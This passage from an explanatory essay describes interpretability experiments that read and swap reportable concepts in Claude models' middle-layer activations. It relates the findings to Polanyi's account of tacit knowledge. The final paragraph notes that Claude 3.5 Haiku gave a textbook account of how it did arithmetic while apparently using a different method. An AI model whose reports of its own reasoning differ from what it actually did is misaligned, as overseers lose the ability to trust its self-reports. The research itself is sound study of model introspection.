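Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer. *J* is a grid of numbers that records how a small change in those activations affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones. *W* is the network's last step, which turns the final activations into a score for each word. The researchers averaged *J* over 1,000 texts, so a high score means the activations tend to make the model say the word in many contexts, rather than only by accident in one text.

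Each word therefore has its own direction in the activations. The J-space is the researchers' name for the patterns that a small number of these directions can produce. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby". This isn't surprising, because they had chosen directions that make the model say words. So they also recorded the model's full activity for various concepts and split it into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6% to 7%, and the part outside. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's five most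 likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. Even this small effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

#### The same information in two forms

The most informative experiments used facts that a model needs both for routine writing and for answering questions. In one, the model had to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. To break its own lines at the right place, it needs to keep track of how many characters a line contains. The researchers gave it three tasks with the same passage:

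| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal result | After swapping forties for sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Give the line length | Some | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | Most | F | S |

Results were similar across 11 passages. The model uses the line length in all three tasks, but only the questions bring it into the J-space. Whether a fact is reportable therefore depends on how the network represents it, and one network can represent the same fact in two ways.

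A Spanish passage gave a slightly different result. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whatever the task. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model labeled the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So even when a fact is in the J-space, not every process uses it from there.

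The J-space also carries steps of reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed its answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 questions. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions throughout the middle layers, the model could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but it failed at nearly all questions with an unspoken step. Its performance on mathematical problems suffered much less if it could write out its working, which suggests that it uses what it writes, even if the writing leaves other things out.

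In an external commentary that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda (2026) reports reproducing the central results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some working memory of this kind, but not of every detail of the account, and he expects the lens to miss important things and give false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

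#### Attending and relying

The line-length experiment fits Polanyi's distinction between what we attend to and what we rely on. A man with a stick relies on the jerks in his palm while he attends to the kerb, and the model relies on the line length while it continues the story. In both cases the information is present and in use, but not in a form that prompts a report. Asking about the line length can change this, just as the man can turn his attention to his palm. By Collins's classification, the model's knowledge of the line length is tacit only in the relational sense, since it can give the number when asked.

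The match is only partial. The model relies on "spider" to reach the number of legs, so Polanyi would count "spider" as a clue, but it is in the reportable part. Polanyi also thought that attending to a clue interferes with relying on it. Having "Spanish" in the J-space did not visibly harm the model's Spanish, though a closer test would be whether asking a model to count characters makes its line breaks worse. Polanyi's skier is vividly aware of his body but has no words for what he feels. The lens can't detect this kind of awareness because it only identifies words. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

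A model might be able to report the results of its steps in arithmetic without being able to report how it got them. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the result of each step, 21, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers. It did not show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. If Opus used an estimate and a rule for last digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, that method may have stayed outside the J-space. This would help explain why Haiku gave the textbook account, but the two studies used different models and tools. In the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare Haiku's answer to the experiment with the swapped photographs, and add that there is not yet enough evidence for such a gap between report and process in the J-space.
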